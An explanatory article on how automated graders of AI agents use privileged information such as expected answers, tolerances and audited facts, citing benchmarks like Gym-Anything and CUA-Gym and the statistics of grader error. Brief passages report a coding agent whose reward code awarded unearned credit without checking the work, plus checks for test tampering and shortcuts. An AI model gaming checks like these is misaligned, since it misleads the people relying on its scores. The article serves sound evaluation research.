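# Giving automated graders the expected answer: privileged information in the evaluation of AI agents

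## What does it mean to give a grader information the agent does not have?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, by clicking and typing in ordinary software, running commands or browsing the web. Developers test agents on large collections of these tasks, and few have time to watch every attempt, so an automatic grader decides whether each one succeeded. The grader may be a short program or a second language model. The test's builder can give it facts that the agent never receives, such as the correct total or the range of acceptable answers. Researchers call these facts privileged information, and they serve roughly the same purpose as an examiner's answer key.

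### Tasks, trajectories and end states

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a system that turns ordinary software into test environments for agents. It defines a task as an environment in a starting state, a written instruction, and a function that scores the record of the agent's attempt. One task uses Aerobridge, a program for managing flight operations. The agent must work out the total flight time, in minutes, of all flight plans that belong to an operator called "SkyHigh Surveyors" and took place in October 2023, then save the number in a text file. The agent looks at the screen, moves the mouse or types, and repeats this with each new screen until it stops or runs out of steps.

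The trajectory is the record of all this, including screenshots, actions and outputs. The end state is what the agent leaves behind, such as files, database entries and application settings. The trajectory can include a claim of success that the end state does not support. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the database may or may not contain a reservation. In the Aerobridge task, the relevant end state is one small file containing a number, while the trajectory shows which flight records the agent opened before producing it.

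### Programmatic checks and model judges

A programmatic check is a grader written as code. For the flight-time task, a few lines could open the text file, read the number and compare it with the right one. Two well-known benchmarks, WebArena for browser tasks and OSWorld for tasks across a whole desktop, use scripts that inspect pages, files, settings and databases for the intended result. Such checks are fast and cheap to run, and they return the same score for the same input. But Anthropic notes that they break on valid answers in an unexpected form. A script that looks for "135" may well reject a file that reads "2 h 15 min". Somebody also has to write the script for each task, and a script that reads only the final file cannot show whether the agent opened Aerobridge.

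A model judge is a language model, often one that also accepts images, that reads the instruction and the trajectory and returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the basic case as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is what is being judged, C is the context given to the judge, and ŷ is the verdict. A model judge can handle "2 h 15 min", and it can assess the steps as well as the result. But it costs more than code, can return different verdicts on the same attempt, and needs checking against human graders.

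Benchmark designers differ on when to grade with code and when to use a model judge. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses model judges only for work that code cannot check, mostly creative or perceptual tasks such as rendered scenes and music production. Aggarwal and colleagues use a model judge throughout, partly because the model-written checking scripts for their tasks often failed to read the files.

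Both checking scripts and model judges can be given privileged information. If a programmer types 135 into a checking script, the script contains a fact the agent lacks. *AgentMercury* (2026), a system that generates simulated businesses for agents to work in, uses code where possible to check a set of hidden conditions against the final state of the database. The two kinds of grader use such facts differently. In a script, the comparison with 135 is the whole procedure. A model judge gets 135 as one line in a long prompt that also includes the screenshots and the agent's own claims, and its verdict need not depend on that line.

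### The flight-time task from the grader's side

In *Gym-Anything*, the judge for the SkyHigh task receives the instruction, the trajectory and a short paragraph of facts. The paragraph gives the correct total flight time, 135 minutes, and the acceptable range, 133 to 137. It also lists the two flights that make up the total, one on 5 October from 10:00 to 10:45 (45 minutes) and one on 12 October from 14:00 to 15:30 (90 minutes). Finally, it describes the distractors in the database, which are flights by other operators or in other months that a correct answer leaves out. A separate coding agent collects such facts, largely from the scripts that set up the task.

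The expected value lets the judge decide whether the number in the file is right. The last item on the judge's checklist is whether the agent saved "the correct total flight duration", but the item does not include the number. Without the value, the judge would have to redo the agent's task from a partial view of the screen, finding every flight in the screenshots, picking out the right ones, subtracting the times and adding the results. With the value, it only has to compare two numbers. The breakdown into 45 and 90 also helps, because if the file contains 90, the agent most likely missed the flight of 5 October.

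The tolerance determines which near misses pass. All the times are in whole minutes, so the sum is exact and the margin isn't needed for rounding. But an agent that counted both the first and the last minute of each flight would get 46 + 91 = 137 and pass. An answer of 138 would fail. Without a stated range, the judge would have to decide whether 137 is an error or a harmless convention, and its decision might change from one run to the next.

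The exclusion is less obviously useful, because the instruction already names the operator and the month. The agent therefore knows which flights to count, though not that the database contains decoys. The exclusion adds little when the judge checks the final number, since any decoy longer than two minutes pushes the total above 137 anyway. It matters more when the judge looks at the agent's working. Suppose the agent's total is too high and a screenshot shows a third flight in the sum. Either the agent made a mistake or the reference missed a flight. The exclusion gives the judge reason to favour the first explanation, and the judge can then fail the step in which the agent selected the flights.

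The agent is not given the answer, 135, but the four times that produce it are in Aerobridge, where the agent can find them and is supposed to, so the answer is not strictly secret.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "privileged information" comes from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. In the standard setting, a program learns from pairs of a description x and a correct label y. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) adds a third element, x*, which a teacher provides during training but which is unavailable when the program is used. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to predict a patient's condition three weeks after surgery from what doctors know before the operation. For past patients, the hospital also has records of complications during the operation and symptoms in the following days. The program can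 learn from these records, but it cannot use them to make a prediction for a new patient because they do not exist yet. Vapnik first called such information "hidden" and later changed the word to "privileged", according to *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013).

*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to evaluation. It defines privileged information as information "only available to the grader and designed to ease the evaluation task". In the paper's experiments, two language models usually answer the same prompt and a third picks the better answer. For example, if the prompt asks for the integral of ln(x), the grader also gets the solution and a short derivation. The paper aims to address a circularity in using models to grade models. The grader cannot solve the hardest problems either, so there is little reason to trust its marks on them.

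Giving a grader extra information borrows fairly loosely from Vapnik's work. In both settings, somebody knows more about the case than its bare description reveals and passes that knowledge to one side only. But Vapnik's setting has a single learner, which has the extra information early and loses it later, while grading involves two separate systems, and the grader has the information when it judges. The mathematical results in Vapnik and Izmailov's paper, which concern how quickly a learner's error falls as it sees more examples, do not carry over to grading.

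For agents, Aggarwal and colleagues use a narrower definition. They define privileged information as ground truth that is absent from the instruction but completely determined by the set-up of the environment. For example, the flights loaded into Aerobridge determine the total. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function V(g, τ) of the goal g and the trajectory τ. Adding privileged information I as a third input gives V(g, τ, I).

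Before the practice had its current name, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described "reference-guided grading" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* as one way of using a model as a judge. They found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to maths problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. They therefore had the judge solve each problem separately first, then added its solution to the grading prompt as a reference. The judge made far fewer errors on a small set of maths questions. This method fits the definition in *Graders should cheat*, but it added no outside knowledge because the reference was the judge's own work. It could not have helped with a problem beyond the judge's ability, and it would not have supplied the SkyHigh total to a judge that had never seen the flight records.

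### Kinds of privileged information

The simplest kind of information to give a grader is an expected value, such as a number, a name or a setting. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a study of agents that search for answers, provides a typical example. Its judge receives the question, the agent's response and the correct answer, with instructions not to attempt the problem and to consider only whether the two answers match.

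That prompt also shows why a tolerance should count as information in its own right. It allows numerical answers "a small margin of error" but leaves the size of the margin to the judge. The SkyHigh task specifies a range of 133 to 137, so the judge doesn't have to choose a margin. Other *Gym-Anything* tasks are vaguer. In one, the agent measures the dip in a star's light as a planet crosses it. The judge receives the expected values, a dip of about 1.4% lasting about 2.7 hours, and a warning that the images are real and therefore noisy, but it must still decide how close the agent's measurements need to be.

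Distractor exclusions describe what a correct answer leaves out. Whoever writes them must know the data well, usually because that person or program planted the distractors.

Unlike a single number, a reference output is a complete finished product, and most of its details are optional. Designers handle this difficulty in various ways. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the judge sees the agent's image beside a reference image and answers one narrow question, such as whether the body motion matches well enough to pass. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, allows a list of acceptable answers. The judge compares the agent's answer with each in turn and accepts it if one matches. *SkillForge* (2026), which deals with technical support for cloud services, gives the judge a human expert's reply to the same customer. The judge strips out greetings and closing remarks, extracts the core action, and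 treats the expert's reply as one acceptable solution among others.

A worked solution also gives the grader the steps that lead to the answer. In another *Gym-Anything* task, the agent writes a report on a clinical trial and must state how many participants are still active. The judge receives the calculation as well as the result: 14 people randomised, minus 3 who completed the trial, minus 2 who dropped out, leaves 9. If an agent writes 13, the judge can infer that the agent probably started from the 18 people screened.

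Task-specific guidelines suit open-ended work, which has no single correct answer. *Graders should cheat* gives the example of a note that a good response about omelettes should mention adding a splash of cold water before cooking the eggs. The paper also counts earlier human ratings, stored search results and image descriptions as privileged information, so the term covers much more than the answer key.

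### General rubrics and source material

A rubric that would read the same for every task gives the grader no privileged information. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), for example, contains nothing about any particular task. It sensibly asks the judge to be neutral and impartial, look for errors, and consider whether the agent's steps are logical.

Task-specific criteria do not necessarily give the grader information the agent lacks either. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built writes a new list of criteria for each task, but only from the instruction. For SkyHigh, it might check whether the agent found the operator's October flights and reported their total, but it could not check whether the total was 135. This is often the best available option on a live website, where no test designer controls the data. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains computer-use agents, uses that verifier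 for such tasks and assesses correctness differently where it has ground truth.

In practice, guidelines are not clearly distinct from general rubrics. Zhou and colleagues argue that guidelines should be as specific to the prompt as possible, in contrast to the broad principles of Constitutional AI, a method for training models on written rules. But in their experiment on RewardBench, a test of how well graders predict human preferences, each guideline covered a whole category of prompts. The gains from that experiment are therefore weaker evidence for giving a grader a specific answer than a reader might expect from the paper's title.

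Source material that the agent also had shows what an answer must be faithful to, whereas a reference answer shows what the answer should be. A judge's notes can contain both. In the clinical-trial task, the judge's paragraph of facts repeats the protocol and site numbers, which are in the instruction, and the enrolment counts, which are in a file the agent has to open. Only the figure of 9 goes beyond what the agent was given. Repeating the rest saves the judge some searching and lets it check whether the agent copied correctly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what model judges need to see, tested both sources and reference answers and found that a reference answer does not work as a substitute for the source.

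Graders can also get better evidence of what the agent did. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) reads the live machine after the agent has finished. In one case, two other graders had passed a run, but the verifier found three recorded clips in the media store when the task called for a single video. In the SkyHigh task, the same access would show exactly which number the agent saved. The verifier would still need the expected value to check that number, or would have to find the flights and add them up itself.

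## How is the hidden information produced, checked and used?

No person has time to work out the expected values for thousands of tasks by hand. Aggarwal and colleagues take most of theirs from the code that builds the tasks, where the answers are already present or easy to compute. Some other groups have a second agent write the checks, and others start from requirements written by professionals. The choice of method affects which mistakes end up in the grader.

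### From setup scripts to a note of facts

Three scripts build each environment in Gym-Anything. The first installs the software, the second loads data and settings that several tasks share, and the third prepares the starting state for a single task. Running them again produces the same starting state, so any answer that depends only on that state is fixed before the agent starts.

Claude Opus, working as a coding agent, builds five seed tasks for each program and tries them out in the running software. Gemini 3 Pro then writes about 75 more per program by imitating the seeds, without running anything. A filter launches each new task, and a vision-language model compares the first screenshot with the task description. In a trial on ten programs, 88.9% of the tasks written from seeds passed this check, compared with 55.2% of those written without seeds. The check catches a program that has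 opened on the wrong screen, but it can't catch a wrong expected total because the total doesn't appear in the first screenshot.

Aggarwal and colleagues write the extraction of the facts as I = Extract(S, p), where S is the set of setup scripts, p is the instruction and I is the privileged information. Extract is a coding agent that reads files and sometimes searches the web, so it can make mistakes. It takes the instruction as an input because the scripts contain many facts and only a few are relevant to the request. If the instruction asked for November's total instead, the same scripts would produce a different I.

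The work needed for extraction depends on the task. For SkyHigh, the agent has to find the two relevant flights and do the sum. In a medical imaging task, the location of the tumour comes with the public dataset that the scripts download. In another task, the agent has to look up the interaction between dabrafenib, a cancer drug, and ketoconazole, an antifungal, in a reference app and leave the result on the screen. The judge's note for that task states that ketoconazole raises total exposure to dabrafenib by 71% and its peak concentration by 33%. It also includes advice to look for a severe or red warning, or a mention of the enzyme involved. These facts probably came from the medical literature, and the set-up doesn't guarantee that the app displays them. If the app's makers rate the interaction as moderate, the note would lead the judge to expect a severe warning that the app doesn't show.

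### Auditing the note

The model that writes a task also records expected values in the task's files, and some of those values are wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore audit the values in three phases before giving any to the grader.

In the first phase, a model reads the task's files without web access. It identifies the dataset and lists every claim about an expected value. It also notes whether each value is typed into a script or computed when the script runs, and whether the data are real or generated.

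In the second phase, a model with access to Google Search looks for the correct value behind each claim. It labels the claim verified, contradicted or unverified, and gives a source and a confidence level. The prompt instructs the model not to "settle for 'unverified'" and to try dataset documentation, academic papers and archives.

In the third phase, a model combines the two sets of results into the final note, leaving out everything unverified. The reason given in the prompt is that "It is MUCH BETTER to have no PI [privileged information] than fake PI". This seems right, because a judge without the total may still reach the correct verdict from the screenshots, whereas a judge that relies on a wrong total will fail every correct attempt.

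The search model in the second phase is told to find a value for everything, so it may take a figure from a similar dataset and mark it verified. The model in the third phase works only from the earlier results, so it can't check that figure against other sources.

Web search also works much better for some tasks than others. Astronomers have published measurements of the planet in the star-dimming task, so a search can confirm the expected dip. Probably no website lists the October flights of SkyHigh Surveyors, an operator that probably exists only in the task's database. Yet the first-phase prompt requires the model to mark every claim as verifiable on the web. Applied strictly, these rules would remove the figure 135 from the note. The published note includes it, so the auditing models presumably accepted the scripts as evidence.

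The audit for a harder set of 200 long tasks, one per program, is better suited to planted data. An agent checks each claim against the data files, calculations made in a live copy of the environment, and web sources. Adding up the flights in the database tests whether 135 is correct, not just whether it matches the task's metadata.

An earlier audit checks the environment itself. The auditing agent must ignore comments in the code and rely on evidence such as screenshots and logs. Aggarwal and colleagues compared audits by the model that had built the environment with audits by a different model, on ten programs. The different model found 2.1 more problems per environment on average, but these were mostly minor, since both kinds of audit caught all the critical problems. In OpenELIS, a system for managing laboratory tests, the builder's model accepted the patient data as realistic. The other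 model opened the loading script and found a hand-typed list, despite comments that the data followed patterns from the World Health Organization.

This audit can also reveal that a task's instruction gives away the hidden answer. One task asked for the number of DNS queries (requests to look up a web address) in a recording of network traffic. The instruction gave "19" as an example of the format, and 19 was the correct count.

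### What the judge receives

A language model turns the instruction and the audited facts into a checklist of five to eight items. The points add up to 100, and harder items are worth more. Every item must correspond to a requirement in the instruction and be visible in screenshots. The same model also writes a short paragraph of verified facts for the judge, so the privileged information affects grading through both the checklist and this paragraph.

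The judge receives only the first three screenshots, the last three and every third one in between, so for a run with 60 screenshots it receives 24. For each item it returns "pass", "partial" or "fail", with a level of confidence and a description of the evidence. It must have clear visual evidence to pass an item, although it may excuse an item as inessential to the task. A separate integrity checklist covers shortcuts, and failing any item on it sets the whole score to zero.

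The scoring prompt lists the expected values under the heading "Privileged Information (verified facts)" but includes no instructions for using them. It does not explicitly require the judge to compare the saved number with 135, or to prefer the note to its own reading of the screenshots if the two conflict. The prompt for judging search agents, described earlier, does explicitly require such a comparison. A capable model will probably treat the verified total as decisive anyway, but this prompt does not require it.

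Sampling can also leave the judge with nothing to compare the right answer with, if the total the agent saved doesn't appear in any of the sampled screenshots.

### The score, with an example

Aggarwal and colleagues define the score of a trajectory τ as

V(τ) = Σ wᵢ · VLM(τ, cᵢ, I)

where cᵢ is the i-th checklist item, wᵢ is its weight in points, and VLM is the verdict of the vision-language model acting as judge. The paper describes each verdict as a yes or no, worth 1 or 0, but the scoring prompt also allows "partial", worth half the points. The formula suggests a separate question for each item. In practice the judge marks all of them in one reply, so a single misread screenshot can affect several verdicts.

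Suppose an agent opens both SkyHigh flights, adds 45 and 90 incorrectly, and saves 125. The checklist items below come from the real task, but the weights and the run are invented.

| Checklist item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the operator's flight plans | 15 | Pass | 15 |
| Identify those from October 2023 | 20 | Pass | 20 |
| View the flight times | 25 | Pass | 25 |
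| Open or create the report file | 10 | Pass | 10 |
| Save the correct total | 30 | Fail | 0 |
| Score | 100 | | 70 |

An agent that overlooked the 5 October flight and saved 90 might get half marks on the second and third items, for a score of 47.5.

Benchmarks built this way report an average score and a pass rate. The average score is the mean of V over all tasks, so the run in the table counts as 70. The pass rate is the share of runs that satisfy every item on the checklist, so the same run counts as a failure.

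Now suppose the judge doesn't have the expected value and accepts 125 as plausible. The score rises from 70 to 100 and the run becomes a pass. Changing one verdict out of five has reversed the result recorded in the pass rate. The pass rate is just as sensitive to errors in the other direction, since one mistaken "partial" on an early item fails an agent that did everything correctly.

Average score and pass rate can rank agents differently. On the leaderboard that Aggarwal and colleagues publish for the long tasks, under a limit of 500 steps, Kimi-K 2.5 has a higher average score than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33.9 against 20.5) but a lower pass rate (5.5% against 6.0%). The gap in pass rate is one task out of 200, so one wrong verdict could close it.

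### Keeping the builder's scripts from the author of the check

Gym-Anything's expected values and its checklists draw on the same scripts. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) deliberately separate the agent that builds a task from the agent that writes its check. Their tasks are for reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a model according to its score on each attempt. A script called the reward code, rather than a judge, inspects the end state and returns a score between 0 and 1.

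The first agent, the Generator, reads the instruction and writes two scripts, one to build the initial state and one to build the golden state, which is the environment as it should look after the task has been completed correctly. The scripts run on separate virtual machines. The second agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward code. It has the instruction, a list of the files and application states the task needs, some notes on the software, and a read-only view of the two resulting environments. It can't open the Generator's scripts or working folder, a restriction Wang and colleagues call an information barrier. Their table of access rights includes the view of both states, although they sometimes describe the reward code as written from the task alone.

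The barrier is meant to address a problem that arises when one agent both builds the golden state and writes the reward code: the code tends to re-check the construction steps instead of the task. In early prototypes, the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts. In one case it saw that the golden state differed by a single spreadsheet attribute, so it wrote code that declared the chart verified without checking it and awarded half the points. Another piece of reward code gave credit for any file at the right location, even an empty one. Both would have accepted the golden state, but their scores would have given the training program little information about whether an agent could do the work.

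The system accepts a task only if both of the Generator's scripts run, the reward code gives the golden state exactly 1 and the initial state exactly 0, and a scan of the code finds none of six banned patterns, such as awarding points just because a file exists. If any condition fails, the Discriminator sends back comments and the agents try again, for up to five rounds.

In one example, the Discriminator caught a mistake by the Generator. The task was to add an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to a workbook, each with its own five values. The Generator accidentally gave the optimistic scenario the pessimistic values. The Discriminator's code scored this supposedly perfect workbook 0.65, and its comments identified the wrong numbers. The Generator fixed them, and the next version scored 1. A single agent could easily have put the same wrong numbers in both the workbook and the reward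 code, and the test would have passed.

That correction was possible because the task specified the right values. In a task like SkyHigh, the Discriminator would have to find and add up the flights itself or take the total from the golden state. The barrier hides the Generator's scripts but not its result, so a wrong total could still end up in the reward code.

Testing the reward code on two states also leaves every state between them untested. In another published example, the agent copies 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet and highlights in yellow the rows where the dollar amounts don't add up. The Generator planted six such errors, and its script records where they are. The reward code awards full marks for that item if six rows are yellow, without checking them against the recorded locations. The code passes both tests because the golden state has the right six rows highlighted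 and the initial state has none, but an agent that highlighted six rows at random would also get full marks for the item.

Further filtering removes some of the bad tasks. Several language models review each task and vote on whether to keep it, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the remaining tasks, and both the reward code and a vision-language judge score its attempts. If the two disagree too much, the task goes back for repair. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks and left 32,112. The attempts test the code on states that neither agent built, but they would expose the yellow-row problem only if Claude happened to highlight the wrong six rows.

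### Rubrics written by professionals

According to *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, first has professionals write a rubric that sets out what correct work requires. Scale then writes code for every item that a fixed check can assess accurately, such as a count or a format. A model judge grades the remaining items, after a human expert has checked that the judge receives all the information it needs.

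The main argument for conversion is consistency. When Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three identical copies of the same output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the code gave all three the same score. The code agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. That figure leaves out the items that the judge had failed, so it can't be used to tell whether the code is too lenient.

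A fault in how Scale prepared files for grading led to the expert's check of the judge's inputs. A judge scored a financial memo known to be perfect at 0.5 because the software that prepared it had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. After Scale added an image-processing step, the score rose to 0.98. Running a grader on the reference answer is an easy way to find this kind of fault, and CUA-Gym similarly requires the golden state to score 1.

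### Rubrics written by an agent that has read the code

In software engineering, an agent typically receives a description of a bug and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a strong model explores the project's repository and writes a rubric before grading begins. The rubric covers the scope of the edits, the requirements in the bug report, tampering with tests and similar misconduct, and likely behaviour when the code runs. Each item has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3. A judge reads the patch, without running it, and gives each item a verdict sᵢ of 0 or 1. The score is S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

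The model that writes the rubric is given the same bug report and repository as the agent it will help to grade, but not the project's hidden tests, the human-written fix or the history of later changes. The rubric is a strong model's judgment of what a good patch involves. It hardly counts as privileged information under the narrow definition used for Gym-Anything, because a repository usually permits several correct patches.

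That opinion is still useful. Raghavendra and colleagues tested it on 500 real bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Qwen3-32B wrote 16 patches for each bug, and the rubric score determined which one to submit. The chosen patch passed the hidden tests for 40.6% of the bugs, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect choice. Choosing with tests written by the same strong model gave 33.6%, and choosing by similarity to a patch written by that model gave 35.0%.

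Exploring the repository accounted for part of the gain. When the model wrote its rubric from the bug report alone, the result fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 points for a second, stronger patch writer. The rubric items also became vaguer. For one bug, the item became whether the patch targeted the code that handles relational operators, instead of whether it added a particular method to a particular class.

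Specific rubric items are easier to judge, but they can fail a good patch that fixes the bug in a different place. The original human fixes all pass the hidden tests, yet they averaged only 0.82 against rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the scope of their edits was a recurring problem. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 review the rubric items failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. Given the tests and the human fix, GPT-5 classed 54% of these items as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as overly specific, redundant or otherwise unhelpful.

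### Cost, coverage and errors

The designs differ most clearly in what the author of the checks can see.

| Source | Author of the checks | What the author sees | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Language model | Instruction and audited facts from scripts, data and the web | Model judge with screenshots and facts |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding agent | Task and both resulting states, without the scripts that built them | Code that reads the end state |
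| Shi and colleagues | Professionals, with later conversion to code | The task, judged by professional standards | Code where possible, otherwise a model judge |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Coding agent | Bug report and repository, without the hidden tests or human fix | Model judge that reads the patch |

Raghavendra and colleagues report that a rubric costs about $0.25 to write and $0.003 to apply to each patch, so grading 16 patches for one bug costs $0.29 in total. Generated tests cost $0.52 for the same job, mainly because the model takes longer to write them. The choice of rubric writer matters more than the choice of judge. Replacing the strongest rubric writers with Qwen3-32B lowered the share of bugs solved from about 54% to 43%. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge gave only slightly worse results than using GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

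CUA-Gym does more work to prepare each task, using two virtual machines, repeated rounds and trial attempts by a strong model. Scoring an attempt then takes very little computation. This suits reinforcement learning, where a full run of 1,000 training steps involves scoring about two million attempts and any inconsistency in a judge would add noise to the training. Gym-Anything has a judge look through dozens of screenshots for every attempt. Scale's approach needs professionals for each new rubric, which makes it the hardest of the four to extend to tens of thousands of tasks.

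Gym-Anything has the widest coverage, with 12,103 tasks across 200 real applications. Its judge requires only that the result appear on a screen, which is possible in almost any program with a graphical interface. CUA-Gym's code has to read the result directly, so Wang and colleagues had agents build 94 imitation web applications that return their contents on request, and added 16 desktop programs. The imitations omit logins, network delays and connections to outside services. The reward code also reads only the end state, so it can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends in the same state.

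Wrong numbers are the most serious risk in Gym-Anything. The checklist and the judge's note come from the same audited facts, so if a wrong total passes the audit, later steps are unlikely to catch it. CUA-Gym has a second agent that may notice such an error, but two agents that misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way will still agree. CUA-Gym's errors tend to be false passes, because mistakes its code doesn't check for go unpenalized. The repository rubrics tend to produce false fails, because the model writing them usually describes one plausible fix, and other correct fixes may not match it. Professionals probably know best what matters in a piece of work, but their judgement can be lost when it is converted to code. In Scale's own test with deliberately corrupted numbers, the generated checks missed many of the errors.

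## Why does it improve grading, and by how much?

Collecting and auditing expected values takes effort, which is worthwhile only if graders make clearly fewer mistakes with them. In most experiments, they do. The size of the gain depends largely on whether the grader could have solved the task itself. Researchers have measured this gain much more carefully for short written answers than for agents.

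### Solving and comparing

As the SkyHigh task showed, a grader given the expected value only has to compare it with the agent's answer, while a grader without it has to solve the task first.

Suppose a grader can solve 70% of the tasks in a benchmark and never makes a mistake when comparing two answers. On the tasks it can solve, all its verdicts are correct. On the other 30% its own answer is wrong, so it fails every correct attempt, and it passes a wrong answer whenever the agent has made the same mistake. Let s be the share of tasks the grader solves, a the share the agent solves, and c the chance that two wrong answers match. If the grader and the agent succeed or fail independently, the measured success rate is

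m = s·a + (1 − s)(1 − a)·c

With s = 0.7, this gives:

| True success rate | Measured rate if wrong answers never match | Measured rate if half of them match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 35% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 63% | 64.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

The grader is worst at measuring good agents. A flawless agent would score 70%, because the grader would fail it on every task the grader itself got wrong. Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid this circularity by giving graders the solution.

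The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since the agent will often fail the same tasks as the grader. Suppose an agent solves 50% of the tasks, all of them among the 70% that the grader can solve. There are no false fails, but the agent and the grader both get the remaining 30% wrong. If their wrong answers match on half of those tasks, the agent scores 65% instead of 50%.

Distractors make the agent and the judge more likely to make the same mistake. Careless addition can produce many different wrong totals, but a well-chosen distractor leads everyone who is misled by it to the same one. Suppose the SkyHigh database contains a 45-minute flight by another operator with a similar name. An agent that counts this flight saves 180 instead of 135. A judge that also counts it gets 180 too, so it passes the run. Asking the judge again won't help if it makes the same mistake each time,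 and a second judge helps only if it isn't misled by the same distractor. Giving the judge the expected value solves this problem because that value doesn't depend on how the judge reads the records.

The risk is greater when the agent and the judge are the same model. Aggarwal and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash as their default judge and also test it as an agent. The audited facts protect against shared errors in finding and adding up the flights, but less so against shared errors in reading a screen, because the judge still has to work out from a screenshot what the agent saved.

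Unlike the judges in this model, real judges see the agent's answer, and often its reasoning, before they have worked out their own. The MT-Bench experiments showed in 2023 that a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a judge about a problem it can solve. A grader that solves 70% of tasks on its own may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

### How small errors distort a score

Even a fairly accurate grader can give a misleading success rate when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the grader passes 5% of the failed attempts and fails 5% of the successful ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and the grader passes 95 of them. The other 900 fail, and the grader passes 45 of those. The measured success rate is therefore 14%, and nearly a third of the 140 attempts that the grader passed were actually failures.

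In general, with a true success rate p, a false-pass rate α and a false-fail rate β, the measured rate is

m = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

When α and β are both 5%, the errors cancel out at a true success rate of 50%. The grader overestimates success rates below that point and underestimates those above it, so a true rate of 90% is measured as 86%.

Hard agent benchmarks are at the low end of this range. On the 200 long tasks in Gym-Anything, the four agents tested with a 500-step limit had pass rates between 3.0% and 7.5%. If the false-pass rate were 5%, an agent that never succeeded would be expected to score 5%. The actual false-pass rate is probably lower, because GPT-5.4 scored only 3.0%, including any false passes. Requiring a run to satisfy every checklist item presumably helps. But even with a false-pass rate of 2%, and the same 5% false-fail rate, GPT-5.4's true success rate would be about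 1%.

Somebody who knew the error rates could reverse the calculation:

p = (m − α) / (1 − α − β)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) follows this general approach, building the judge's true- and false-positive rates into its estimate of a model's performance. It argues that most existing methods either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections to them. Estimating the error rates usually requires people to grade a sample of attempts, and the rates can differ between agents. A judge that makes the same mistakes as one agent has a higher false-pass rate for that agent, so applying a single correction to every agent would favour it. An extension of the paper's method lets the judge's accuracy vary across kinds of output.

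The two kinds of error are rarely equally common. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, compared a model judge with human raters on answers by GPT-4o. The raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The judge agreed with them in 88.3% of cases, while 10.8% were false fails and 0.9% were false passes. The false fails were often answers that were correct but underspecified. As a result, the judge gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters.

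The judge failed 15% of the correct answers and passed about 3% of the wrong ones, a difference that the 88.3% agreement figure doesn't show. At the same error rates, it would report a score of about 11% for a model that got only 10% right. It would therefore be nearly accurate for a weak model but ten points too low for a good one, so it would understate the difference between them.

### The evidence from agents

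Aggarwal and colleagues compared three graders with human verdicts on 60 randomly chosen runs by Gemini 3 Flash: their checklist judge with privileged information, a direct judge (a vision-language model that gives a single pass-or-fail verdict), and a set of programmatic checks written by a model.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Runs out of 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist judge with privileged information | 93.3% | 56 | 84% to 97% |
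| Direct judge | 81.7% | 49 | 70% to 89% |
| Model-written scripts | 43.3% | 26 | 32% to 56% |

The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, to the counts. They are wide, and the gap between the two judges is seven runs. Because both judges graded the same runs, the best test uses only the runs on which they disagreed. If the checklist judge was right every time they disagreed, two equally good judges would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. If the direct judge was right on all four runs that the checklist judge got wrong, that chance rises to about 12%. The checklist judge is probably better, but 60 runs are too few to determine by how much.

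The agent's low success rate also makes high agreement easier to reach. Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% of tasks on the whole test set. If the sample was similar, about 14 of the 60 runs succeeded, and a grader that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 77% of the time. The direct judge's 81.7% would be only slightly better than that, and the scripts would be much worse. The scripts did poorly mostly because they had trouble reading files. Aggarwal and colleagues note that checks written by people could be more reliable.

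The measured success rate also depends on the direction of the checklist judge's four errors. With 14 true successes, four false passes would raise the rate from 23% to 30%, and four false fails would lower it to 17%.

The judge agreed with people on 90.9% of individual checklist items. If its errors were independent, it would mark every item on a six-item checklist correctly only about 56% of the time. The overall verdict is more accurate than that because a run that fails several items still fails if the judge gets one of them wrong. But a single wrong mark is enough to fail a successful run, so on tasks that agents usually complete, the same judge might agree with people less often than it did here.

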